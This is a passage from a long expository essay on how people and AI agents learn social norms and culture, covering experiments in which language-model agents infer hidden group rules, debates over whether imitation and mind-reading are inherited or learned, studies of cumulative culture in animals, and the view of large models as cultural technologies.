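| Capitals, smiley (again) | Reply | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The reply makes a lowercase rule unlikely, which makes a smiley rule more likely as the explanation for the earlier silence. If she had instead copied both features after the first silence, a reply would have had a probability of 0.95 under all four possibilities, so both estimates would have stayed at 0.65. She could have kept posting that way for years without learning which feature mattered. To find out whether a habit is a norm, she needs to see what happens when someone, not necessarily her, leaves it out.

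Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer could not reason from one rule to another in this way, because it updated its belief about each rule separately. It used this shortcut because 68 possible rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to check one by one. The shortcut was part of the reason it accepted false rules.

### A debate with an unstated entry rule

Wynn and colleagues put language-model agents in a situation much like that of the woman on the forum. A newcomer, in most experiments a small model called Gemma-3 4B, answered 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. It could discuss each one over three rounds with two other agents, which ran on GPT-5-nano and knew the group's rule. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, they shared their answers and reasoning, which improved its accuracy. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer watched the others during the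 first question and gradually took part more after that.

The researchers drew up 48 silly rules. Some concerned ordinary features of a text, such as containing a musical note, ending with "(end)" or using the word "true" exactly twice. Others used invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and".

The simplest version of the newcomer had a record of its last ten debates in its prompt. It seldom followed the rule, even when Wynn and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. However, the researchers never told it that the group might have a rule. They told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. A person who kept receiving "No response." might suspect a fault in the software. The result shows that these models did not discover a rule when nothing prompted them to look for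 one, but not that they are unable to.

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate model that rewrote the newcomer's draft before the others saw it. They tried four designs:

| Module | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrote the draft to match past conversations between members |
| Infer + Edit | Put the rule into words, then applied it to the draft |
| Contrastive | Compared members' messages with messages that had met with refusal |
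| Theory of Mind | Kept estimates of what each member took the rule to be, and revised them after every debate |

The modules helped, but how much depended on the design, the model inside the module, and the type of rule. Direct Edit was the best design, following the rule 61% of the time on average. Across the designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with about 35% for the two weaker models. Agents followed rules that required a single insertion, such as a symbol, 61% of the time on average, but followed rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time.

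A model can find the rule and still score low. For example, it may know that it should use a word exactly twice but miscount. Wynn and colleagues' comparison condition removed the rule instead of stating it, so it cannot separate failures to find the rule from failures to follow it. Some of the differences in scores were also unrelated to how hard a rule was to infer. When the rule was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with one model did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 2% of the time for "zorbax".

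### Copying the members' quirks

The next experiment gave individual members quirks that the group did not enforce. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module wrote that every message must contain all four. In general, the better a module followed the rule, the more it copied the quirks, and many modules copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The two modules that took refusals into account copied the quirks somewhat less.

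As with the steps for preparing cassava, copying everything was sensible in one respect, because adding an extra star took almost no effort and removed any risk of refusal. But the module's written rule was still wrong, and the module had access to evidence against that rule, because members kept debating each other whether or not they shared a quirk. Direct Edit's copying is less informative, because it was instructed to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in the examples, which include quirks.

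Wynn and colleagues therefore set up a test in which copying the quirks left less room for the rest of the message. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members longer quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply in almost every combination, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, although an agent that could identify which behaviour mattered could have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Preschoolers, by contrast, copied a useless step less when it destroyed something valuable.

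The researchers infer that the agents kept copying, because those that had previously copied the most now lost the most. That is plausible, but counting the sonnets would give stronger evidence. Long quirks also fill the examples with irrelevant text, which could make a small symbol harder to notice even for an agent that copied nothing.

### A café with hidden rules

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in a different setting. Their newcomer moves around a simple grid drawn as a café and has two errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The 50 possible rules fall into four families. Access rules restrict where agents may go, for instance by forbidding the left door. Procedure rules restrict how or when they may move, for instance by forbidding two moves in a row. Coordination rules set the shape of the queue, and allocation rules divide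 doors, seats and space among the agents, sometimes by shirt colour.

Agents can break the rule, but when one does, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the rule and gains 10 for each errand it completes. It spends 200 steps in the café among other agents, at least one of which ignores the rule. After every step, it writes down its best guess at the rule. It is told that a rule may apply, that its goal is to infer the rule, and what a red cross means.

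Li and colleagues then froze the final guess and tested the newcomer in new episodes. They designed these episodes so that the shortest route would break the rule, and an agent could not succeed by luck. Joint success required completing both errands with no breaches of the rule.

| Joint success in the café | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, rule stated | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
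| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All rules | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0%, and four small open models scored between zero and 3.3%. The errands themselves were easy for the best models, and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when Li and colleagues stated the rule, so most of its failures came from not finding the rule. The models could also apply what they had learned in places they had not seen before, such as a library or a bank, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

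Li and colleagues also trained two conventional reinforcement-learning designs, which used no language and learned only by trial and punishment. Both performed badly, and the better one reached only 12.7% after a million training steps on each rule. In the tests, both stood still for more than half of their steps, which avoids breaking rules but completes no errands.

The human scores need careful interpretation because each is the best result anyone achieved on that rule. Fifty adults each tried two of the 25 rules, so each rule had about four attempts. If every attempt either succeeded completely or failed, and each person had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.59⁴, or 0.88. The human figure is therefore compatible with a typical person doing worse than Claude Opus 5 or much better. Li and colleagues collected the human scores to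 check that people could solve the tasks, and the scores do show that.

### Learning from what happens to others

The models' written guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps or so and then levelled off, although the models went on breaking rules and receiving sanctions. Guesses improved most after the model broke a rule itself, less after it saw another agent receive a red cross, and hardly at all after it saw agents behave acceptably. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other colour groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this guess without receiving a cross, but the model changed its guess only after it was sanctioned itself.

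People can learn rules by seeing others sanctioned, whereas a newcomer without this ability has to break each rule to learn it. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people also adjust how they punish after watching how others do it.

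But the set-up may have exaggerated the models' weakness. In Li and colleagues' published prompts, the model gets a written note when it is sanctioned, and its memory records those steps. Crosses on other agents appear only in the current picture, and the memory holds no separate record of them once the picture changes. A model might therefore miss or lose this evidence before it could reason about it. Listing every agent's sanctions in the text would show how much of the difference remains.

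The scoring is also imperfect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored all the guesses, including its own. When 30 people checked its ratings, about 70% of their responses agreed with them, but the participants had already seen the model's scores and explanations.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on exercises based on 33 of the rules and kept the other 17 for testing. In some exercises the model had to choose a permissible action, and in others to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule. Training on each type separately raised its accuracy from 26% to 56% at choosing and from 53% to 80% at judging. After training on both types together, the model's joint success in the café rose from zero to 13.7%, or about 7 of 51 episodes. Its guesses still hardly changed after it saw what happened to others. Practice with evidence that someone else had collected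 apparently did little to teach the model to gather and use evidence itself, though a larger model might have gained more.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol had merely copied what others did. For eight rules on which it had scored 100%, they gave all the other agents an unenforced habit unrelated to the rule, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never named the habit as the group's norm. This seems to contradict Wynn and colleagues' finding that agents copied quirks indiscriminately.

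The results contradict each other less than they seem to. On the other two rules, which forbade a particular door, the model's performance got worse. In one case it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, so it did include the habit in its account of what the group required. The test also left out every rule that the model had found difficult, where a habit might have misled it more. Wynn and colleagues counted copying directly, whereas joint success does not show whether an agent copied a habit, since an agent that paused after every move could still finish its errands without breaking a rule.

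False rules were common in the café even without added habits. Li and colleagues split each model's final guess into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm. For example, the model correctly described one queue but added an exit route and some areas to avoid. An agent can succeed while following a few unnecessary rules. Similarly, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer found most of the real rules while accepting many false ones.

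Model strength probably explains part of the remaining difference. The newcomer in the debates was a small model, and no model in its class did well in the café. But the module rewrote the newcomer's messages, so the module's strength should matter more. The stronger model used in the module followed the rule more often but also copied more quirks, so within that range, greater ability did not make the module more selective.

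The sanctions also differed in how much information they provided. A red cross marks a single move by one agent, whereas "No response." applies to a whole message, which might be missing any of dozens of features. The café agents were also told from the start that they were looking for a norm. The newcomer in the debates was not, although most of its modules were. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the strongest models into the debates, vary whether the instructions mention a rule, and count the quirks the models copy.

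Neither team tested children, so the comparison with preschoolers rests on very different tasks. The teams also did not measure whether the newcomer would object when somebody else broke the rule, as three-year-olds do when a puppet plays a game wrongly. An agent that loses 20 points for each red cross has reason to avoid the forbidden door whether or not it represents the rule as binding on everyone. Researchers could let the agent mark others, with a small penalty and no reward for doing so, and see whether it marks those that use the forbidden door.

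## Whether the capacity for cultural learning is inherited or learned

If an agent in the café marked rule-breakers even when doing so left it worse off, researchers would want to know where that inclination came from. Psychologists ask the same question about children, and they disagree on the answer. Tomasello thinks children inherit the basic skills and motives of cultural learning. Cecilia Heyes, who explains norm-following as a product of general learning, thinks children build most of these skills from what the people around them do and say.

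Both sides accept that every mental ability depends on genes and experience together. They disagree about what made these abilities effective. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) calls an ability a cognitive instinct if its distinctively human features were shaped mostly by natural selection among genes, and a cognitive gadget if they were shaped mostly by cultural selection, in which people with a better version of the ability passed it on to more learners. She places imitation, mind-reading (working out what others think and feel) and language near the gadget end of the scale between the two.

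She again uses reading as her model. Reading began only 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, too recently to be an instinct. Yet skilled readers have specialised brain areas, and some reading disorders are heritable. Psychologists have treated similar findings about mind-reading as signs of an instinct.

Heyes thinks that genetic evolution made humans friendlier than other apes, more attentive to faces and voices, and more interested in the effects of their own actions. It also improved memory, self-control and the general ability to learn which things go together.

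Tomasello objects that children cannot learn the basic skills of imitative learning from culture, because those skills make culture possible. Heyes can answer that simpler learning starts the process. A baby who likes faces often looks at her mother's eyes. If something interesting tends to appear where her mother looks, ordinary learning from reward can teach the baby to follow her mother's gaze. She can then use that skill to learn other skills.

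This answer removes the circularity if each step needs only what the earlier steps supplied. But it may skip joint attention, which Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) criticize Heyes for neglecting. Rewards could teach a baby where to look without teaching her that she and her mother are looking together.

### Matching a movement one sees to a movement one feels

When a baby copies an adult who pokes out his tongue, she sees his tongue but only feels her own. She has to match two experiences with nothing obvious in common, which psychologists call the correspondence problem. In one theory, babies inherit a system that translates between what they see and what they feel. Heyes objects that nobody has explained how this system would work, and proposes that babies learn the matches one at a time.

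When a baby watches herself close her hand, she sees and makes the movement at the same time, which strengthens a link between seeing it and making it. She cannot see her own face, so for facial movements she needs a mirror or an adult who copies her. Activities in which people make the same movement together can create links for movements of the rest of the body. Once a link exists, seeing the movement makes it easier to produce. She can then copy new actions by combining movements she has already linked, as speakers build new sentences from familiar words.

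Andrew Whiten, who ran the experiment with the opaque and clear boxes, doubts that babies get enough of this experience. Parents spend most of their time doing things that do not match what the baby is doing, such as cooking or changing nappies, and nothing tells her which moments are matches. But a learner can find a match without such a signal if she is sensitive to how much her own action changes what she sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adult pokes out his tongue in 10% of the moments after the baby does, and in 1% of other moments. He talks in 40% of moments, whatever she has done. The differences are:

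tongue: 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09

talking: 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

In this example, the baby should link her tongue to the adult's, although he talks four times as often as he copies her. The example does not show that real adults copy babies often enough to form this link, and Heyes agrees that researchers need more information about how often they do.

Her main evidence comes from training studies. Adults do not usually imitate a robot's movements. In a 2005 study by Clare Press and colleagues, people briefly practised making the same movements as a robot, and afterwards imitated it as much as they imitated other people. Other training has strengthened or abolished imitation, or reversed it so that seeing one movement prompts a different one. Imitation also has limits consistent with learned links between seeing a movement and making it. People who had watched someone press a sequence of keys could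 reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed.

These results show that experience can change imitation, but the adults studied could already imitate, and experience might also change an inherited system. Heyes accepts that the studies do not prove how imitation develops, but argues that her theory predicts the results and that they are hard to reconcile with the rival theory.

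The two sides also mean different things by imitation. Heyes means moving one's body the way someone else does, which is closer to mimicry than to Tomasello's imitative learning. Infants who touched the lamp with a nose or a cheek had learned something from the adult, but their movements did not match hers. Whiten points out that copying exact movements plays little part in more than 50 reports of overimitation. Heyes agrees that such copying matters mainly for gestures and other social behaviour. Even if she is right about how children match movements, she still needs to explain how they recognise goals.

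### Whether newborns imitate

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and M. Keith Moore reported that infants in their first weeks copied facial and hand gestures. Babies that young have had little chance to learn the links that Heyes describes, so the finding became the main evidence for an inherited ability to imitate. The first of their experiments tested only six infants.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. Each infant saw 11 displays, including facial expressions, hand gestures, sounds and two moving objects. If infants imitate, they should poke out their tongues more at an adult doing the same than at any of the other ten displays. They did so more than at objects, hand gestures or an adult making sounds, but about as often as at an adult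 who opened her mouth or made a happy or sad face. None of the nine gestures the researchers scored passed this test.

When mouth opening was the only comparison, as in many earlier studies, the infants appeared to imitate tongue protrusion at one week and nine weeks, but when the comparison was the happy face, they did not appear to imitate it at any age.

*Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018) listed 11 flaws in the study. It argued that eleven displays in a row would tire a newborn and that 30 seconds of each was too short. Some infants were drowsy, and newborns cannot produce an "ee" sound. The researchers also reanalysed the data, comparing responses to the tongue display with the average response to the other ten. At every age, infants poked out their tongues more at the tongue display than at the others, by 0.24 to 0.40 standard deviations.

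Averaging the comparisons hides the problem that the original study had found. Suppose infants poke out their tongues 0.5 times in 15 seconds at any silent, moving face, and 0.3 times at anything else. Three of the ten comparison displays were silent faces, so their average would be:

(3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.36

The tongue display would score 0.5, well above the average, though no infant had imitated anything.

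Meltzoff and colleagues have a good argument against requiring the tongue display to beat all ten comparisons separately. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about eight of the ten would be expected to succeed. At nine weeks, nine succeeded, including the comparisons with at least two of the three silent faces. But these infants were no longer newborns, and they had seen the displays at earlier visits. Meltzoff and colleagues also note that parents knew the gestures and might have practised them at home.

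In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, including seven members of the 2016 team, later combined 336 results from 26 papers. They found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large. However, the results varied greatly, and none of 13 differences in method, such as how long infants watched and how the researchers held them, explained why. Results did differ by research group, and six of the 16 groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also reported larger effects, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing often went unpublished. The groups that consistently found imitation might instead share some technique they did not report. In more than half of the studies, for example, the researchers did not report whether infants had seen the experimenter's face before the test.

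Age is another possible explanation. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most of the failures came from studies of infants more than a week old. That would fit a response that fades early, but the reanalysis of the 2016 data found the largest effect at nine weeks.

Newborns may have a slight tendency to match tongue protrusion, but the evidence for a general ability to imitate at birth is poor. This weakens Meltzoff's theory more than Tomasello's, because Tomasello classes copying tongue protrusion as mimicry, and his evidence for imitative learning comes from children of about a year and older. Inherited traits can appear after birth, as teeth do, so the absence of an ability at birth does not show that children learn it.

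### Children in three cultures, and apes in human homes

If children build imitation from experience, those with different experiences might develop it at different ages. In 2011, Tara Callaghan and colleagues tested one-year-olds in three very different settings, two of them small-scale societies without writing. In some of the tests, children watched an adult's failed attempts, as in Meltzoff's 1995 study. According to Tomasello, basic imitative learning skills appeared at similar ages in all three settings.

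The result fits an inherited timetable, but Heyes's theory can explain it too. Babies everywhere watch their own hands and see people reach for things, so they could learn the same lessons at the same age. A better test would look for an experience that some babies get much less of. Gusii mothers rarely look at their babies. If adults there also seldom copy babies' faces, and mirrors are scarce, Heyes's theory predicts that Gusii infants will be late to imitate facial expressions but not hand movements. There would be less reason to expect this gap if the translation system were inherited.

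Both sides can also cite the finding that human-raised chimpanzees imitate better than other chimpanzees. Experience with people evidently builds some of the skill in a species that did not evolve human culture. Heyes likes Claudio Tennie's suggestion that ape imitation is a gadget humans have lent to apes.

Tomasello replies that children are still far better than apes at imitative learning wherever researchers have compared the two directly. But the comparison he cites, from 2007, used sanctuary apes, so differences in upbringing could explain part of the gap. Any gap that remained after an equal upbringing would suggest an inherited difference, though that difference could lie in the friendliness and attention to faces that Heyes already counts as inherited.

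Twin studies are of limited help because they explain why people differ in an ability, not why nearly everyone has it. The number of fingers people have is inherited, for example, but someone with nine has usually lost one in an accident. In one twin study, genetic differences accounted for about 30% of the variation in two-year-olds' imitation. In another, identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins in mind-reading at age five.

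### Learning about minds from conversation

The strongest evidence that such a capacity is learned from other people concerns mind-reading, the ability to understand what others think. Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged among deaf children who came together in schools. The first pupils learned it when it had very few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. A second group, about ten years younger, learned a version with more of these signs. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the older group was less likely to pass a test of understanding false beliefs. If people learned to understand beliefs mainly by examining their own minds or watching others, the older group should have done better, because they had about ten more years of practice.

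The comparison is good evidence that talk about minds contributes to explicit reasoning about them, although it was not a controlled experiment and the groups may have differed in other ways. But the same history also offers some support for inherited motives, because deaf children with no shared language created one.

In studies of eye movements, apes and infants who cannot yet talk sometimes look towards the place where a mistaken person is about to search. Heyes argues that they do this through a different process from explicit judgement about beliefs, perhaps one that responds only to simple features of the scene. She cites evidence that doing a second mental task at the same time disrupts people's explicit judgements but not these quick responses. If she is right, children could be sensitive early on to what others will do and still need conversation to learn what a belief is.

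The evidence therefore supports Heyes on explicit mind-reading and makes her account of how children match movements plausible. It does not settle whether children inherit a motive to share goals and attention, or inherit only a general liking for people that experience turns into such a motive.

### What the dispute implies for machines

Heyes sides with researchers in deep learning, the method behind language models, on how much general-purpose learning can achieve. She also cites computer simulations in which a system for learning sequences handled complex sentences much as people do, without built-in constraints specific to language. Whiten suggests testing her theory of imitation in a similar way, by building a robot with only the associative mechanism she proposes and seeing whether it comes to imitate.

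If Heyes is right, a machine could in principle acquire the skills of cultural learning without engineers designing each one. But it would need the right kind of experience, which more text would not always provide. To match movements it sees to its own, a robot has to move and see similar movements at about the same time, and pretraining on text doesn't provide that experience. A machine is more likely to learn mind-reading from text, because novels, letters and arguments contain many explanations of what people think.

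Text may not teach everything that mind-reading requires. The psychologist Ian Apperly argues that skilled mind-reading has no fixed code to learn. It depends on knowing which facts matter in a particular situation, which he thinks people learn through a long social apprenticeship. A language model can learn many such facts from text, but pretraining gives it no experience of misjudging a friend and having to make amends.

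Heyes's theory also does not imply that data alone would be enough, since it holds that children start with a liking for company and for getting a response. If Tomasello is right, data alone would leave out more. A model might then describe joint goals and norms accurately but have no tendency to pursue or uphold them. Developers would have to supply that tendency in some other way, perhaps through a training reward. A machine need not inherit a motive just because children do, since developers choose what its training favours.

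In the experiments with hidden rules, the models that did well were the ones that researchers had told to look for a rule. This hints that a model can be able to find a rule without being inclined to look for one, but the tasks and models differed too much for a firm conclusion.

Some theorists have argued that children must inherit knowledge of grammar because what they hear is too limited for a general learner to work it out. Language models can help to settle this argument. If a model with no built-in grammar learns grammar from a body of text, then a general learner can learn it from that text. This is relevant to children only if the text resembles the language a child receives, and most models have been trained on thousands of times more. If a model failed to learn grammar from only as many words as a child receives, that would not prove that children inherit this knowledge, because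 the model would also lack a child's experience of seeing, acting and being with other people.

A model's success in learning a skill would show one way to learn it, but not that children learn it that way. Models also learn from text written by people who already understood minds, so their success cannot explain how that understanding first arose.

Models would be more useful in experiments that nobody could perform on children. Researchers could train two identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on text with all talk of thinking, knowing or believing replaced by the same amount of other text. If the second model did equally well on grammar but worse at predicting what a mistaken person will do, that would support the idea that a general learner can learn about minds from such talk. This would make Heyes's explanation of the Nicaraguan result more plausible, though only studies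 of children could show whether children learn from such talk in the same way.

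## Passing knowledge on and improving it

A girl who learns to prepare cassava from her mother learns what her mother knew. If every generation did only this, the method would never improve. But somebody must have been the first to grate the root, and somebody, perhaps centuries later, the first to let the pulp stand. Cumulative culture is this build-up of improvements over generations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it produces things no one could have invented alone.

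### How the ratchet works

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. In Tomasello's metaphor, faithful transmission is the catch, because it holds an improvement in place until someone makes the next one.

A simple model shows why faithfulness matters so much. Suppose each generation adds b improvements to a craft and passes on a fraction f of those it inherited. The number of improvements N changes from one generation to the next as:

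N(next) = f × N + b

If each generation adds b improvements to a craft and a fraction f of the existing ones survives each handover, the total levels off at b / (1 − f). With one new improvement per generation, the total is 2 if half survive, 10 if 90% survive, and 100 if 99% survive. Doubling the rate of invention only doubles the total, while cutting losses from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. The model assumes that improvements are independent, which is seldom true, but it explains why psychologists interested in technology spend so much time studying imitation.

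Groups sometimes lose knowledge. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tasmania, whose inhabitants lost some of their more complex tools, probably because the population had become too small and isolated to keep the skills going. When only a few people know how to make a tool, the skill can disappear if they die before teaching it to others.

Learners also have to keep the good changes and drop the bad ones. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how far people can improve something this way without understanding it. Participants moved four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, and the next person saw the last two wheels and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In other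 chains, people also passed on a written theory. Those who inherited a theory about one of the two relevant physical factors tended to focus on that factor and overlook the other, much as a lesson can discourage a child from exploring.

The experiment shows that copying whatever worked best can be enough. It does not show that understanding is useless, and the encyclopedia does not settle how much causal reasoning adds. Not every craft needs exact copying. If a potter can see from a finished pot how it was made, emulation will preserve the design. Exact copying becomes more valuable as products get harder to improve. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, which reports a tournament between learning strategies, suggests that people have surrounded themselves with things so refined that blind copying is often beneficial. For example, few people who tinker with a mobile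 phone improve it. This may partly explain why children overimitate.

### Bees, chimpanzees and puzzle boxes

Many animals have traditions, but an individual animal might be able to work out everything in them for itself. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* that this is true of most or all ape culture, as Tomasello and colleagues had suggested for nut-cracking. If so, ape culture can never exceed what one ape can invent. Two studies published in March 2024 challenged the idea that only human culture can go further.

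Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built boxes that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab and then a red one to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the bees that the researchers trained as demonstrators needed about two days and a temporary reward under the blue tab to learn the task. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator, and five learned to open the box without any reward for pushing the blue tab.

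van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting in the ball, and push it shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next two months, 14 others learned the skill, all of whom had seen it succeed at least nine times.

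Nityananda (2024), in *Social learning and culture in bees*, replies that the bee study does not show cumulative culture. People had taught the demonstrators, so the bees invented nothing, and the observers did not improve on what they learned. He also thinks ordinary learning from reward can explain the result. Bees are attracted to other bees, so an observer would follow the demonstrator to the tabs and share the sugar water. All five successful observers had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, which brought the first step close to the reward. The five observers whose demonstrators made two separate pushes all failed. Bridges and colleagues also suggest that an observer close behind a squeezing bee would make the same movements without needing to imitate.

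Nityananda goes too far in arguing that following the demonstrator closely did not matter. His reason is that the successful and unsuccessful observers did not differ significantly in how long they followed. But the successful ones followed for an average of 35 seconds per session and the others for 16, and with only 15 bees, even a real difference of this size could easily fall short of significance.

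Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the technique itself or only learned which objects to use and where. The researchers moved the machine to a new position for the second phase, and no group tried it there without a demonstrator. However, chimpanzees that had watched more successes learned sooner. In the statistical analysis, watching others accounted for at least 18.5% of the learning, and possibly all of it.

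Both studies provide good evidence that animals can learn from others what they failed to discover alone, but no evidence that they improve on it. By contrast, pairs of homing pigeons found increasingly efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer, but a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports such improvements even in simulated navigators without sophisticated communication or thought.

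Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, reject the claim that cumulative culture is uniquely human. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, agree, and propose that human culture differs because it can keep accumulating indefinitely. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives Morgan's example of cooking breakfast for his sons. Getting the pots out, measuring the ingredients and stirring are subgoals, each with its own steps. If an animal cannot plan such nested sequences, its traditions will reach a limit however faithfully it copies. This is still a hypothesis, but it puts more emphasis on what learners can imagine doing next than on how accurately they copy.

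### The case for calling models a cultural technology

A language model passes on far more than any one teacher could, and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues argue that passing things on is essentially all it does. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) begins by distinguishing passing on beliefs and practices from finding out what is true. People can pass on a belief or a practice whether or not it is right. To find out what is true, they have to guess how the world works, act on the guess and revise it if it turns out to be wrong. Cumulative culture needs imitation so that people don't have to start from scratch, and it needs innovation so that there is something new to imitate.

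The next premise is that a large model learns the patterns in text and images that people have made, and that predicting those patterns well does not require checking them against the world. If a million pages repeat a mistake, a model that also repeats it will have a low loss. Yiu and colleagues conclude that large models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, that help people use what others have found out. On this view, it makes no more sense to ask how intelligent "an AI" is than to ask how intelligent a library is.

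*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses many facts about farming, shipping and demand into one number that a shopper can use without knowing any of them. Large models condense what people have written, and can also rearrange it. Someone who asks a model for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes the process of transmission, as printing did.

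They think this makes it a mistake to talk about machines as agents, though none of them think it makes the models unimportant, since print helped bring about revolutions. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point about agents in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The argument is right that a model's knowledge of etiquette or organic chemistry comes from people, and that users reach other people's work through it. But the conclusion that models are not agents also requires the premise that a system trained on what people have made can only pass it on. That does not follow from where the data came from. Children also learn language from other people, and then say things nobody has said before. Yiu and colleagues themselves point out that a pupil may answer an exam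 question correctly from memory or from an understanding that would also let the pupil predict something new, so they tested what the models could do.

### Hot coffee and a plant pot

In the main test, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. People associate the lid with the sleeve, but it would not help. The plant pot would keep the heat off even though it looks nothing like a sleeve, and the succulent is irrelevant. To choose the plant pot, a person has to ignore what usually goes with coffee and think about what would work.

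The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and the 30 adults 95.7%. Yiu and colleagues asked five then-current language models the same questions, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. The models did much worse than the children, often choosing the lid. But when asked which object went best with the usual tool, the models did almost as well as the children (88.4%) and adults (84.9%).

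A second line of research used an on-screen machine that lit up when the right block or combination of blocks was on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The language models struggled to answer questions about the machine from a written description of what the children had tried. This comparison is less even than the first, because the children chose their own experiments and the models could not.

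These results come from models of around 2023. Models of late 2026 are much more capable, so there is little reason to expect the same failures. But giving a new model the old questions would not test this, because the answers have been in print for years. Even in 2023, some models cited the researchers' earlier papers when answering questions about the machine. A fair test would need new problems, preferably ones where the useful object is an odd choice that no website recommends.

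The test is also easier than the word "innovation" suggests, because children only have to choose from a few objects. In 2011, Sarah Beck and colleagues set a harder problem. A small bucket with a handle sat at the bottom of a tall, narrow tube, and children could retrieve it by bending a pipe cleaner into a hook. Children aged three to five consistently failed to think of this, and children did not do as well as adults until about eight. Yet even the youngest could easily make the hook after watching someone else do it, and four-year-olds could pick out a ready-made hook as the right tool. Bruce Rawlings and Cristine Legare call it a paradox that humans have made smartphones and aircraft but young children cannot invent a hook.

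Most four-year-olds would therefore fail a strict test of invention and pass a test of imitation. Yiu and colleagues took this same pattern in language models as a sign that the models are cultural technologies. Gopnik could reply that children discover much in other ways, as the block experiments show, and that inventing a tool also takes planning skills that mature late. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that failing to invent something is poor evidence about what kind of thing a learner is.

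### Two discoveries in mathematics

By 2026 large models could innovate, at least in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

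The second result concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. According to the Jacobian conjecture, another polynomial map can undo such a map if a certain measure of how it stretches space is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A mathematician can check such an example by calculating the stretching measure and finding two inputs that give the same output, which means that no map can recover the original input from that output.

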